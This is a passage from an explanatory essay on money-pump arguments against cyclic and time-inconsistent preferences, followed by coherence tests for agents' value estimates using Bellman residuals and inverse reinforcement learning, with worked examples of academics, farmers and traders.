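| Full to assistant | full | assistant, less $20 | accept |

She makes one trade and keeps the assistant post, which she prefers to the contract she started with. Rabinowicz shows that this kind of pump fails against a sophisticated chooser, however long the cycle is. She correctly predicts where the first trade will lead, so she makes it only if she prefers that outcome to keeping what she has.

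### A dean who repeats his offers

In 1997, Rabinowicz discovered that the pump works even against a chooser who foresees it, if the dean is persistent. Suppose he makes one offer a day for three days, and if she refuses an offer, he repeats it the next day. Her final contract then depends only on how many offers she accepts.

| Offers accepted | Final contract |
|---|---|
| None | full |
| One | assistant, less $20 |
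| Two | associate, less $40 |
| Three | full, less $60 |

On the last day, she accepts whatever the dean offers, because she prefers it to what she has and no more offers will follow. On the second day, she knows she will accept the last offer. If she has already made one trade, accepting leads to three trades in total and refusing leads to two, and she prefers full less $60 to associate less $40. If she hasn't, accepting leads to two trades and refusing leads to one, and she prefers associate less $40 to assistant less $20. Either way, she accepts. On the first day, accepting therefore leads to three trades and refusing leads to two, so she accepts again and makes all three trades, knowing she will end up with full less $60.

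The proof for any number of days is by backward induction. On the last day she accepts, whatever she holds. Take an earlier day with m days still to come, and suppose she will accept on each of them, whatever she does today. Suppose also that she has made k trades so far. She will end up with k + m + 1 trades if she accepts today and k + m if she refuses. One more trade always takes her one step further round the cycle, to something she prefers even after the extra fee, so she accepts today as well. By induction, she accepts every day.

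She would rather refuse every offer and keep the full professorship than pay $60 for it. But she can't count on refusing the last offer, and because she will accept it, refusing today only leaves her one step short of where she wants to be. Persistence doesn't help the merchant in the same way, because if the farmer turns down his first swap and he offers it again on day 1, she no longer wants the 16.

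### Trust after an irrational move

Critics of backward induction object to its assumption that a chooser can expect to act rationally even after making an irrational move. To decide whether to refuse the dean's first offer, the academic has to predict what she would do after refusing it. But if backward induction is right, refusing is irrational, and it isn't obvious that she should trust herself to be rational after that.

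Gustafsson shows how such doubts can block the pump. She might expect that, after accepting the first offer, she would foolishly refuse the next two and be left with the assistant post, less $20. She might also expect that, after refusing the first offer, she would accept the next two and get the associate post, less $40. If so, she should refuse the first offer, because she prefers the associate post. Accepting it would be irrational, and the foolish refusals she predicts would occur only after that irrational move. Her expectations are therefore consistent, and the dean never gets her back to where she started.

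Rabinowicz replied that in a short pump, a chooser who begins with firm trust in her own rationality could dismiss a wrong move as an isolated mistake. That is plausible for a three-day pump. But the pump works only if she keeps trusting herself, and the reply shows only that she may.

Rabinowicz (2001), in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, came close to a better answer with a problem in which foresight makes her pass up free money. In our example, the dean would offer to swap her full professorship for the associate post, then the associate post for the assistant post, then the assistant post for the full professorship plus a $20 bonus. The first refusal ends the series. She would refuse the last offer and keep the assistant post. Foreseeing this, she would refuse the second offer and keep the associate post, so she refuses the first and keeps the full professorship. She misses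 a bonus she could have had by accepting every offer, which is self-defeating, but nobody has taken anything from her.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, found a related problem in which she does pay. She again starts with the full professorship, and the dean makes these offers in order until she accepts one:

1. Pay $20 to keep the full professorship and hear no more offers.
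2. Swap the full professorship for the associate post, free of charge.
3. Swap the full professorship for the assistant post, free of charge.

If only the assistant post were left, she would take it. She would therefore take the associate post when it came up, since she prefers it to the assistant post. At the start, she is in effect choosing between the associate post and the full professorship less $20. She prefers the latter, so she pays $20 for a contract she could have kept by saying no three times.

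Every move that backward induction recommends here ends the series, so the argument only assumes that she is rational, and trusts her own rationality, at points she can reach without an irrational move. Suppose that refusing to pay the $20 is rational. Then she still trusts her own rationality when the dean offers the associate post. If refusing that post were also rational, she would go on to take the assistant post. But she prefers the associate post, so refusing it can't be rational, and she takes it. She foresees this at the start and so prefers to pay the $20, which means that refusing to pay is not rational, contrary to the supposition.

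Gustafsson and Rabinowicz extend this to a ruinous version. The dean first offers the full professorship for $1,000,000.02, then the associate post for one cent less, then the assistant post for another cent less, and continues round the cycle until he offers the assistant post for one cent. If a difference of one cent never reverses her preferences, she prefers each offer to the next and accepts the first. This requires her preferences to stay the same however much money she has lost, a far stronger assumption than the one behind the $20 fee.

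### Paying to avoid a foreseen change of mind

Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, use an upfront payment against choosers whose preferences contain no cycle. An *ambiguity-averse* chooser prefers bets with known odds. Suppose one urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, another holds them in unknown proportions, and one ball will be drawn from each. The chooser prefers a ticket that pays $100 if the ball from the known urn is red to one that pays $100 if the ball from the unknown urn is red. She also prefers the known urn when the tickets are on black.

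Now suppose she is going to learn whether the two balls have the same colour, but not what colour they are. If they match, the two red tickets pay in exactly the same cases, so she will be indifferent between them. If the balls differ, her attitude to the red tickets could go either way:

- **She finds unknown-red at least as good as known-red.** She then prefers known-red today, but whatever she learns, she will be willing to swap it for unknown-red.
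- **She prefers known-red.** When the balls differ, known-red pays exactly when unknown-black does, and unknown-red pays exactly when known-black does. So she must also prefer unknown-black to known-black. Today she prefers known-black, but whatever she learns, she will be willing to swap it for unknown-black.

In both cases she can foresee that her preference between two tickets will disappear or reverse, whatever the news.

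Elga and Gustafsson then turn this into a pump. In the case with the red tickets, suppose she holds a known-red ticket that carries a small charge. A trader offers to let her keep it and not hear the news if she pays a little more. If she declines, she will hear the news, and he will then offer to swap her ticket for an unknown-red one with no charge. She would accept whatever the news, because avoiding the charge is enough to make her prefer the unknown-red ticket. But today she prefers the known-red ticket, even with the charge and the extra payment, to the unknown-red one. So she makes the extra payment, although she could have kept her ticket without it by hearing the news and refusing the swap.

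Elga and Gustafsson describe earlier results of this kind as more demanding. Teddy Seidenfeld's 1988 argument used the strong form of backward induction, and a 2009 example by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein involved a naive chooser. The new pump requires the chooser to be rational only at points she can reach by rational moves. It also assumes that her preferences are complete and transitive before and after the news, and that a small enough payment never reverses a strict preference. The remaining premise, *Learning Elimination*, is that once she learns something, payoffs in the cases it rules out no longer affect her choices.

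They consider this premise undemanding, and many theories that allow ambiguity aversion are compatible with it. But Machina's chooser would reject it, because the risks she has already run affect what she wants next. The argument also doesn't apply to choosers who can't compare some options, such as the farmer with a range of probabilities for a dry summer. Gustafsson gives separate money pumps for them.

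The second half of the argument also applies without ambiguity, as with the sophisticated farmer, whose preferences reverse because time passes and not because she learns something. Suppose she starts with the promise of 16 on day 2, and knows that on day 1 the merchant will offer her an immediate 10 for it. She would accept, but on day 0 she values keeping the 16 at 0.33 more than getting the 10. She will therefore pay the merchant 0.1 to withdraw his offer in advance, although she could have kept the 16 for free by refusing the offer on day 1.

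Strotz would call this payment precommitment, and it is sensible given what she expects to do. It is also a money pump, because she pays the merchant to remove a temptation that he created. Laibson's sophisticated consumer is safe because her goods for the last two days are already divided as she will want them on the second day, so she doesn't need to guard against changing her mind.

### Resolute choosers and vicious cycles

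A resolute chooser avoids these losses by keeping to her plan. When the dean repeats his offers, the academic can reach any of the four outcomes in the table. She won't choose the full professorship less $60, because she could have it without the fees. If she chooses any of the other three, she doesn't pay for the contract she started with.

But she likes each of the four outcomes less than one of the others, so if she may choose only an outcome to which she prefers no other, she can't choose at all. Rabinowicz points out that preferences between pairs don't have to determine what to choose from a larger set. He calls a cycle *benign* if some choice from the whole set is still justified, and *vicious* if none is.

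Gustafsson discusses a rule that makes the academic's cycle benign. It excludes an outcome only if some other outcome beats it and everything that it beats. The full professorship less $60 beats only the associate post less $40. The full professorship without fees beats both of these, so the rule excludes the full professorship less $60 and allows the other three outcomes. If her cycle is vicious, however, no plan is justified, so she has none to stick to. McClennen avoided this problem by assuming that a reasonable way of evaluating options always leaves at least one acceptable. A sophisticated chooser doesn't face the problem, because the dean only asks her to compare two options at a time, but she loses her money whether the cycle is benign or vicious.

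Gustafsson argues that resoluteness doesn't justify cyclic preferences even when it stops the pump. If adopting a plan changes the chooser's preferences, she has escaped by giving up the cycle, which is what the argument was meant to show she should do. If it makes her unable to accept later offers, she has an option that wasn't in the original problem, and the dean could put a high price on it. If it changes neither her preferences nor her abilities, she has to turn down something she prefers, all things considered, at the moment of choice.

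She might instead care whether she was pumped, and so prefer the associate post to a full professorship she has paid to get back. Gustafsson thinks this would be irrational, because once she can no longer have the full professorship for free, the lost opportunity is a sunk cost. This argument is less convincing to someone who, like Machina, thinks that how a person reached an outcome can matter.

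### Inconsistent behaviour that no trader can exploit

These pumps all work on someone who acts on her pairwise preferences at every step, but people can follow other rules. In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) start from behaviour instead of preferences. They formally define invulnerability to money pumps, formulate a requirement they call maximal opportunism, and show that behaviour can satisfy both while violating every standard consistency assumption.

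Recovering standard theory requires two conditions in addition to maximal opportunism. Together, the three imply that the agent chooses according to a single ranking and satisfies the sure-thing principle, Savage's version of independence. So a trader's inability to pump an agent does not show that the agent has consistent preferences, let alone that it maximises expected utility.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed a rule of this kind in 2017, and Gustafsson notes that Cubitt and Sugden had suggested a similar idea. Whenever she can, a *self-regulating* chooser avoids any option that, given the later choices she would allow herself, might lead to an outcome she wouldn't choose from the full set. In the pump with the upfront payment, paying $20 leads to the full professorship less $20. She wouldn't choose that from the full set, so she refuses to pay and the pump fails.

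Gustafsson designed another pump for the academic. Suppose she holds a ticket that will give her one of the three contracts, each with probability ⅓. If she pays the dean $20, he will let her keep whichever one she draws, and he will make no further offers. If she refuses, he will wait until she has drawn a contract and then offer her the one she prefers to it, for $40.

| Contract she draws | Contract the dean then offers for $40 |
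|---|---|
| Full | assistant |
| Associate | full |
| Assistant | associate |

She would accept any of these offers. Refusing to pay the $20 therefore gives her an equal chance of each contract, less $40, and paying it gives her the same chances, less $20. She would choose neither from the full set, because it also includes keeping the ticket and paying nothing. Since she can't avoid both, self-regulation doesn't rule out paying, and she pays $20 for a ticket she already had.

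This doesn't conflict with Cubitt and Sugden's result, which shows only that some inconsistent behaviour is safe. An academic who refused every offer after the draw would lose nothing. But she would have to turn down a contract she prefers, so Gustafsson would say she had made herself safe by choosing irrationally.

### Exploitation, change and irrationality

A trader can exploit someone whose preferences never change, as happens to the academic. Changing preferences can also hurt someone without any pump. In another of Laibson's examples, a sophisticated consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for the three days and trades in a competitive market until she has 3, 2 and 1. By her preferences on each of the three days, she is worse off than if she had never traded. But no trader has pumped her, since she still has 6 units in total and has more on the first day than before. *Changing Tastes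 and Effective Consistency* finds that changing tastes generally expose a consumer to a pump, but that some consumers with changing tastes are safe when they trade in a market.

It is harder to say whether exploitability proves irrationality. Gustafsson's argument that it does uses two principles. The first is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free. The second is that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force someone to violate a requirement of rationality in even one possible situation. Under the second principle, someone with cyclic preferences is no more rational just because she has never met an exploiter.

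One objection is that paying the $20 upfront is the right decision, given what she would do if she refused. Gustafsson agrees that it seems rational, but says the argument is against her preferences, not that decision. Her preferences are why she can't rely on herself to say no three times.

Another objection is that money-pump arguments prove too much, because an endless series of offers seems to trap even someone with ordinary preferences. Suppose a trader keeps offering such a person a little more money, but if she accepts every offer, she has to give it all back and pay a penalty. Each offer still looks worth accepting. Gustafsson replies that an expected-utility maximiser who uses foresight can't be required to accept every offer. Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge that an argument from money pumps to irrationality needs a result of this kind, showing that the recommended preferences are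 not open to pumps themselves.

Rabinowicz thinks that exploitability alone proves nothing about rationality. He says we should judge an attitude by the reasons for it as well as by its results, and that there can be good reasons for cyclic preferences. In his example, someone compares a hundred options in a hundred respects. Each option after the first is better than the one before it in ninety-nine respects, and the first is better than the last in ninety-nine respects too. If she prefers whatever is better in nearly every respect, her preferences form a cycle. Similarly, someone who expects to be brainwashed has good reason to distrust her future beliefs, although this exposes her to a series of bets that together guarantee a loss.

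Rabinowicz compares a person's successive selves to a married couple, and a trader can also pump such a couple. Suppose the wife prefers y to x and x to z, while her husband prefers z to y. The trader lets the wife swap x for y, then the husband swap y for z, then the wife swap z for x, and charges a fee each time. The couple ends up with x and less money, although neither of them has cyclic preferences.

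The comparison with the husband and wife fits the farmer better than the academic. The farmer wants different things on day 0 and day 1, and the merchant profits from the disagreement. Gustafsson points out that in the pumps against cyclic preferences, a person's earlier and later selves want exactly the same things, and each knows what the earlier ones did. One would expect them to be able to coordinate. Rabinowicz similarly recognises that the academic, unlike someone who expects to be brainwashed, doesn't expect her preferences to get worse. His argument about reasons still applies to her, but her loss doesn't come from disagreeing with a later self.

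## When are value estimates inconsistent?

An agent whose goals never change can still turn back halfway through a plan because its estimates of the value of different situations are inconsistent with each other.

### Fixed goals, conflicting estimates

Suppose a farmer cares only about money and doesn't discount. At home she can sell a cartload of barley for 10, or pay 1 to drive it to a crossroads. At the crossroads she can sell to a dealer for 8, or pay 1 to drive home again. She correctly assigns a value of 10 to being at home, but she remembers the crossroads as a good place to sell and assigns a value of 13 to being there.

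| Where she is | Her best option | What it seems to be worth | Her estimate for the place | Bellman residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | drive to the crossroads | −1 + 13 = 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Crossroads | drive home | −1 + 10 = 9 | 13 | −4 |

She drives to the crossroads, finds that the dealer's 8 is less than the 9 she expects from going home, and drives back. She has the same barley and is 2 poorer. Unless she lowers her estimate for the crossroads, she will set out again.

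A naive chooser behaves the same way. At home, this farmer uses a remembered number to value her arrival at the crossroads, but once there, she compares the actual options and gets a different answer.

More careful calculation would help the farmer with the cart, though it wouldn't stop the farmer who deals with the merchant from changing her mind. The farmer with the cart has made a mistake, and she would agree that she had wherever she was. If she looked one step further before leaving, she would see that the crossroads offers only 8 or 9, value the trip at 8, and sell at home for 10. Unlike the sophisticated gym-goer, she would not have to give up anything she wanted. Looking further ahead does not always solve the problem, because on a longer journey the wrong estimate may lie beyond the point where she stops looking.

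### A table of stored values

John Wentworth (2024), in *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, compares an agent's value estimates to a *cache*, a store of results that a program keeps so that it doesn't have to compute them again. His first example is a cache of Fibonacci numbers, in which each entry should be the sum of the two before it. If three neighbouring entries are 3, 5 and 11, we can tell from these alone that at least one is wrong, but not which one. Wentworth calls a cache *coherent* if small groups of entries satisfy the relationships they should.

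He then applies this idea to a game. A player has a whole number from 0 to 99 and ten turns to change it. On each turn, the player picks one of four operations:

- double the number if it is divisible by 5, and otherwise leave it alone
- add 2
- subtract 1
- halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1

An operation that would take the number outside the range does nothing. The score depends only on the final number. The player keeps a table of the best final score obtainable from each number at each step.

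From 23, the four operations lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70. The entry for 23 at step 5 must therefore equal the largest entry for those four numbers at step 6. This is the Bellman equation with no reward before the end and no discounting.

Suppose the score is the final number. With one turn left, the entries for 22, 23, 25 and 70 are 24, 70, 76 and 72. With two turns left, the entry for 23 is 76, which the player reaches by adding 2 to get 25, then tripling it and adding 1. Going straight to 70 gives a higher number after the first turn but a final score of only 72.

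The full table has 1,100 entries, of which 100 are the scores of the final numbers. Each of the other 1,000 must pass a check like the one for 23. If they all pass, a player who always moves to the number with the highest entry gets the best possible score.

Now suppose someone changes the entry for 22 with one turn left from 24 to 60. That entry fails its check. The entry for 23 with two turns left still passes, because 76 is still the largest of its four numbers, and a player who starts from 23 loses nothing. A player who has 7 with two turns left should add 2 to get 9 and finish on 28. Because of the false 60, this player moves to 22 instead and can then finish on 24 at best. As Wentworth notes, an agent falls short of its goals when its path reaches the corrupted part of the table.

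Wentworth thinks human values become corrupted like this all the time. People learn to value things as means to their ends, partly from experience and partly from what others tell them. Someone who hears that spreading a certain message is very important may start to value spreading it, whether or not it serves anything else they want.

The player's final goals enter the table only at the last step. The check on 23 is the same whether the player wants a high number, a low one or exactly 37. An observer can therefore test the table without knowing what the player wants. If the table fails, no way of scoring the final numbers would make all its entries correct.

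A failed check shows that the numbers in the table are inconsistent, but the player's choices have to be tested separately. If someone adds 5 to every entry for step 6, all the checks linking step 5 to step 6 fail, but the player makes exactly the same choices as before. Wentworth therefore goes too far in concluding that a system acting on such a table doesn't maximise any utility function over final outcomes.

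### Rewards that make any table consistent

The test depends on the game paying nothing until the end. If rewards can arrive at every step, Wentworth points out, some set of rewards makes any table correct. Take any values V̂(s, t), and suppose that action a leads from s to s′. Let the reward be

r(s, a, t) = V̂(s, t) − V̂(s′, t + 1).

Then r(s, a, t) + V̂(s′, t + 1) = V̂(s, t) for every action. The largest of these sums is also V̂(s, t), so the Bellman equation holds at every entry. (Wentworth's formula reverses the sign of the difference.) In the number game, the false entry of 60 for 22 becomes correct if adding 2 to 22 on the last turn earns a bonus of 36, as long as none of the other three operations leads to a total above 60.

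The formula makes all actions in a state equally good, so it accounts for the table but not for what the agent does. A different formula accounts for both. Start with the original rewards and subtract each state's Bellman residual from every reward in that state:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − residual(s).

The right side of the Bellman equation falls by the residual and so equals V̂(s). Since the values of all actions in a state change by the same amount, the same action still looks best.

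The hopeful farmer who valued a bad market at 10 had residuals of −4 at Low, 0 at High and 1.8 at Harvest. Under the new rewards, feeding the barley to her animals at Low brings 10 instead of 6, and storing it at harvest costs 2.8 instead of 1. With γ = 0.9, storing is then worth −2.8 + 0.9 × 15 = 10.7, as she estimated. All her estimates are correct for a farmer with these rewards, and her policy is the best one for that farmer.

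This works whenever the Bellman equation has a unique solution, as it does with bounded rewards and either a final step or a discount factor below 1. The farmer with the cart has no final step and no discounting. Her new rewards are −3 for driving out and 3 for driving back, so she could repeat the trip forever, always expecting 10 but earning a net reward of 0 each time.

Several papers on inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour contain results of the same kind. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, works with values for state-action pairs. For any continuous function Q and any γ below 1, the rewards

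R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]

make Q the one correct set of optimal values. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that if the policy is fixed, rewards that depend only on the state are enough to produce any value function.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a version for agents that satisfy a soft Bellman equation and so take every action with some probability. Given any such policy π and any value function v, exactly one reward function yields both:

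f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)].

Here λ measures how much the agent gains from keeping its choices random. The first term gives lower rewards to actions the agent rarely chooses, and the last two are the discounted form of Wentworth's difference. Since v can be anything, even perfect knowledge of the agent's policy doesn't constrain its values at all.

An observer can therefore call estimates inconsistent only relative to fixed rewards, and the transition probabilities have to be fixed too. The hopeful farmer's residual of 1.8 at harvest disappears if the chance of a high price is 0.3 instead of 0.5, because the expected value of the next state is then 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 10 = 13. Her residual at Low would remain, since nothing uncertain happens after that state.

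This is not much of a problem for the farmer, because her accounts show that feeding the animals saves 6, not 10. It is a bigger problem when nobody knows what the agent cares about along the way. One reader of Wentworth's post gave the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt but also to always act honourably. If Bob turns down a profitable but dishonourable deal, a test based only on his final bank balance will classify him as inconsistent, even though he is doing exactly what he wants.

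Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, reply to the complaint that anything can count as maximising some utility function. They agree this is true if the function can reward whatever the system does at each step, but they think the interesting question is whether a system maximises utility over something specific, such as the state of the world at a later date. They compare the problem to electric fields. For any field, some arrangement of charges would produce it, but in a region with no charges the field has to obey strict laws. Consistency similarly limits an agent's values during steps where it receives no reward.

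This is a good answer for an agent with a known, distant goal. It doesn't settle whether a given agent has such a goal, and Bob has other goals too.

### Testing choices without a table

Many agents don't keep a table of values, or don't let anyone see it. Wentworth therefore also asks whether a policy could have come from some consistent table. His example is an agent that has a cookie, a carrot or a pizza:

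- with a cookie, it swaps for a carrot when it could have kept the cookie
- with a carrot, it swaps for a pizza when it could have kept the carrot
- with a pizza, it swaps for a cookie when it could have kept the pizza

Suppose this is the agent's last choice, so only the food it finishes with matters. If the agent chooses an option only when it is strictly better, a carrot must be worth more than a cookie, a pizza more than a carrot, and a cookie more than a pizza. No numbers satisfy all three conditions. Wentworth gets this contradiction by requiring an agent to randomise between equally good options, so an agent that never randomises must strictly prefer each option it chooses.

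If the agent may break ties however it likes, the conditions are weaker, and some values satisfy them. A carrot must then be worth at least as much as a cookie, a pizza at least as much as a carrot, and a cookie at least as much as a pizza, so all three have the same value. If the agent always prefers a fourth food, such as soup, to these three, soup could be worth 1 and the others 0. But if the cycle includes every possible outcome, only the trivial value function satisfies the conditions. It gives every outcome the same value, so every policy is optimal.

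Wentworth and Lorell extend this to agents with more choices still to make. If an optimal policy sometimes picks state A over state B and sometimes B over A at the same step, the two states must have equal values. An optimal policy reaches the best outcome available, so the final outcomes it would reach from A and from B must also have equal values. Each such conflict adds an equation between the values of two final outcomes. They prove that a policy is optimal only for the trivial value function if and only if these equations link all the final outcomes.

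The proof of the other direction groups outcomes that must have equal value. If more than one group is left, the policy's choices between groups can't form a cycle, because a cycle would have merged them. The groups can therefore be ordered from least to most preferred, and numbering them in that order gives a non-trivial value function for which the policy is optimal.

The same reasoning applies to nearly optimal agents. If the agent loses at most ε on each of the three swaps, the values of the foods can differ by at most 2ε. The theorem requires an agent that sees the whole state and knows where each action leads. Wentworth and Lorell expect that it would be easy to extend to random transitions, but their proof fails if the agent is unsure what state it is in.

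Their simplest example is a policy that never moves, in a world where every state can be reached from every other. It picks A over B when it is at A and B over A when it is at B, so all states must have equal values. They stress that the theorem involves no traders or money pumps. This is an advantage when testing whether a system is pursuing a distant goal, but it also means that an agent can fail the test without being exploitable. Nobody can pump an agent that never moves, because it refuses every trade. And if all outcomes are equally good, the agent that cycles from cookie to carrot to pizza hasn't lost anything either, whereas the academic did because she also cared about the $60.

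### When no two paths meet

The test compares choices that lead to the same outcomes from different starting points. Another reader of Wentworth's post pointed out that some environments never allow this comparison. If the states form a tree, with exactly one path to each state, then every deterministic policy is optimal for some non-trivial values.

One way to choose those values is to score each final outcome as minus the number of times the path to it departs from the policy. From any state, following the policy to the end adds no departures, while any other action adds at least one, so the policy's action is always strictly the best.

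The reader's example was a language model, a program that writes text by adding one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the state is the whole text so far, only one path leads to each text, so the states form a tree and every such program passes the test. *From r to Q∗* (2024) uses this tree structure to prove that reward functions and optimal values match one to one for language models. The proof works backwards from the ends of the texts and, as the paper notes, requires that no state can recur. Xu's formula gives a similar result without a tree, because a discount factor below 1 makes the solution unique.

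The test excludes nothing when different paths never lead to the same state. A lack of loops doesn't guarantee this. In the number game, no state ever recurs, because the step number is part of the state, but a player can still reach 25 from 23 by adding 2 or from 26 by subtracting 1.

Enlarging the state, as the indebted farmer did, weakens this test. Each added detail separates paths that would otherwise meet, and if the state records the entire history, no two paths ever meet and every policy passes. For example, an academic can't be shown to be inconsistent in this way if she insists that a full professorship regained after three swaps is a different outcome from one she never gave up.

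The best response is probably to let the final values depend only on what the agent is supposed to care about. If a language model's task is to answer a question, two texts that give the same answer can count as the same outcome, even if they reach it differently. The model can then fail the test if it steers towards one answer after some openings and a different answer after others, when both answers are available each time. But someone has to decide which differences matter, and justify that decision on grounds outside the test.

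### Consistent but wrong

A table can also pass every check between neighbouring steps and still be badly wrong. Suppose a player of the number game wants the largest final number but uses a table made for someone who wants the smallest. All 1,000 checks succeed, and the mistake appears only when someone compares the last 100 entries with the actual scores.

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, study how far a residual reveals the error in an estimate. They look at estimates of what a fixed policy will earn, so the Bellman equation has no maximum in it. Write e(s) = V̂(s) − V(s) for the error at state s. The true values satisfy the equation and cancel out, which leaves

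residual(s) = γ E[e(s′)] − e(s).

The residual depends on how the error changes from one state to the next. If neighbouring estimates are wrong by similar amounts in the same direction, most of the error cancels.

Suppose γ = 0.99 and an agent's value estimates are all 100 too high. The residual in every state is 0.99 × 100 − 100 = −1. (Fujimoto and colleagues subtract in the opposite order and get +1.) The residual is still −1 when the agent chooses its actions, because adding 100 to the value of every next state adds 99 to every option and doesn't change which is best.

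| Errors along an endless path, with γ = 0.99 | Residuals |
|---|---|
| +100 in every state | −1 in every state |
| +1 in every state | −0.01 in every state |
| +1 and −1 in turn | −1.99 and +1.99 in turn |

Errors of 100 can thus produce smaller residuals than errors of 1, because an error is the discounted sum of all residuals from the current step onward, with the sign reversed. Residuals of −1 at every step give an error of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, while residuals that alternate in sign mostly cancel. Fujimoto and colleagues show that if the largest residual has size 1, the largest error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

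An error of 100 can be this hard to detect only on an endless path. In the barley tree, the value after the last sale is fixed at zero, so if the farmer adds 100 to her estimate for Low, the residual there is 6 − 106 = −100.

The two kinds of error also affect behaviour differently. An agent whose estimates are all 100 too high still makes every choice within the problem correctly. It goes wrong only if it has the option to leave. For example, it would refuse a payment of 50 to give up a prospect worth 10, because it values that prospect at 110. Errors of +1 and −1 are much smaller, but they can change which of two similar options looks better.

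A residual of zero at one state guarantees an accurate value there only if the residual is also zero at every state the agent could reach from it. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states and no rewards, so all the true values are zero. The only recorded step goes from the first state to the second. With γ = 0.99, an agent could value the first state at 99 and the second at 100. The residual at the first state is 0.99 × 100 − 99 = 0, and the error can't be detected at the second state because the data contain no step from it.

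Fujimoto and colleagues found the same problem when they trained neural networks to predict the rewards of simulated robots. One method directly minimised the squared residual, while another, *fitted Q-evaluation*, repeatedly moved its estimates towards targets computed from earlier estimates. For a humanoid robot, with data from a very noisy version of the policy, the direct method had an average squared residual of 0.07, but its average error was 63% of the average true value. Fitted Q-evaluation had an average error of 10%, even though its average squared residual was about 484.

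The residual was more useful when the data came from the policy itself. With such data, among estimates trained by the same method, those with lower residuals also had lower errors, probably because a method tends to repeat similar mistakes. Ranking estimates from different methods by residual still failed, even with a million recorded steps. The direct method had the lowest residuals and usually the highest errors.

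## Can trades force a sure loss on an agent with inconsistent value estimates?

An agent with a nonzero Bellman residual puts two values on the same thing. The hopeful farmer values her harvest at 10.7, but by her own estimates, storing it is worth 12.5. A trader would like to buy at the lower price and sell at the higher. Whether he can depends on what she is willing to trade and what he knows.

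### The terms of trade

Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, describe a setting they call the *sportsbook*. An agent posts prices on a board, as a casino does, but a trader may either buy or sell at any price on it. For an agent with value estimates, the matching assumptions are these:

- The estimates are in money, and each extra dollar is worth the same to the agent.
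- The agent will buy or sell a *position* in any state s for V̂(s). A position includes the right to choose the actions and all the rewards from then on.
- The estimates stay the same throughout the trades.
- Both sides know the estimates, the rewards, and the probability with which each action leads to each state.
- Both can borrow and lend at an interest rate that matches the discount factor, so that 1 today grows to 1/γ one step later.

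A trader can sell the agent a position he doesn't own by promising to pay the agent whatever that position would have brought in, which is called selling short.

The interest rate has to match the agent's discounting because otherwise ordinary impatience would look like inconsistency. If γ = 0.9 and banks pay no interest, a trader can give the agent 0.9 today for a promise of 1 at the next step. The trader gains 0.1 for certain, but that gain is just interest on a high-interest loan the agent was willing to take.

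The assumption about knowledge rules out another unfair advantage, since someone who has seen how a coin landed can take money from anyone who hasn't, however sensible that person's beliefs are. Zollman and Dorst therefore require that the trader have no evidence the agent lacks, and they would also bar him from using calculations that are too hard for the agent. A trader who looks for residuals easily meets the second condition, since an agent that looks one step ahead does the same calculation whenever it chooses an action.

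### Why swaps alone can't do it

Suppose the trader only offers swaps between states, as the dean did with his three contracts. To move from s to s′, the agent will pay at most V̂(s′) − V̂(s). If the trader leads it from s₁ to s₂ and so on to sₙ, and then back to s₁, the most he can collect is

[V̂(s₂) − V̂(s₁)] + [V̂(s₃) − V̂(s₂)] + … + [V̂(s₁) − V̂(sₙ)] = 0.

Each estimate is added once and subtracted once, so the total is zero however wrong the estimates are. With estimates of 3, 7 and 5, for example, the agent will pay up to 4 for the first swap but must be paid at least 2 for each of the other two. The dean could collect three fees only because no set of numbers could represent the academic's preferences.

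To make money, the trader needs something to happen between trades that the estimates misprice. Suppose V̂(A) = 10 and V̂(B) = 6, with no discounting and no rewards until the game ends. An agent in A moves to B after one step, and an agent in B stays there and receives 6 at the end. The estimate for B is therefore right, with a residual of zero, and the estimate for A is 4 too high, with a residual of 6 − 10 = −4.

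The trader waits until the agent is in B and offers to move it to A for 3.9. An agent that looks one step ahead compares 6 for staying with 10 − 3.9 = 6.1 for moving, so it pays. One step later it has drifted back to B, and the trader repeats his offer. After ten rounds, the agent is where it started and has lost 39. (If it looked two steps ahead, or learned from the repeated falls, it would stop paying.)

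The changes in estimated value around this loop still add up to zero, because the agent gains 4 from the swap and loses 4 from the drift. But the agent pays the trader for the gain and receives no payment for the loss.

Now suppose that being in A brings a reward of 4, which is what the formula in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* gives when the next state's value, 6, is subtracted from A's value, 10. The estimate of 10 is then correct, because 4 + 6 = 10. The agent pays 3.9, collects 4, and returns to B with 0.1 more than it had. The trader collects as much as before, but the agent also gains, so repeatedly paying to return to the same state does not by itself show a sure loss.

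An observer therefore can't tell from the payments alone whether the trader is exploiting the agent, because he also has to know what the agent gets from being in A. The same goes for the agent with soft values, which values a state at about 2.10 when every action there brings 1. If it pays that much for the state, it loses about 1.10, unless being able to choose is worth that much to it. From here on, all rewards are in money.

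### Sell high, buy back one step later

The trader can sell the agent a position in A for 10, wait one step, and buy the position back for 6, so he doesn't have to lead the agent round a loop.

The same trade works for any state whose residual isn't zero. Suppose the best action in s, by the agent's estimates, brings a reward r and leads to s′ for certain. If the agent buys the position, takes this action and sells the position back one step later, its gain in today's money is

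r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s).

The Bellman residual at s is r + V̂(s′) − V̂(s). If it is negative, the agent has overvalued the position. A trader can sell the agent the position for V̂(s), let it take the action and collect r, and buy the position back for V̂(s′). The agent loses the absolute value of the residual. If the residual is positive, the trader instead buys the position for V̂(s), takes the action, collects r, and sells the position back for V̂(s′), gaining the residual.

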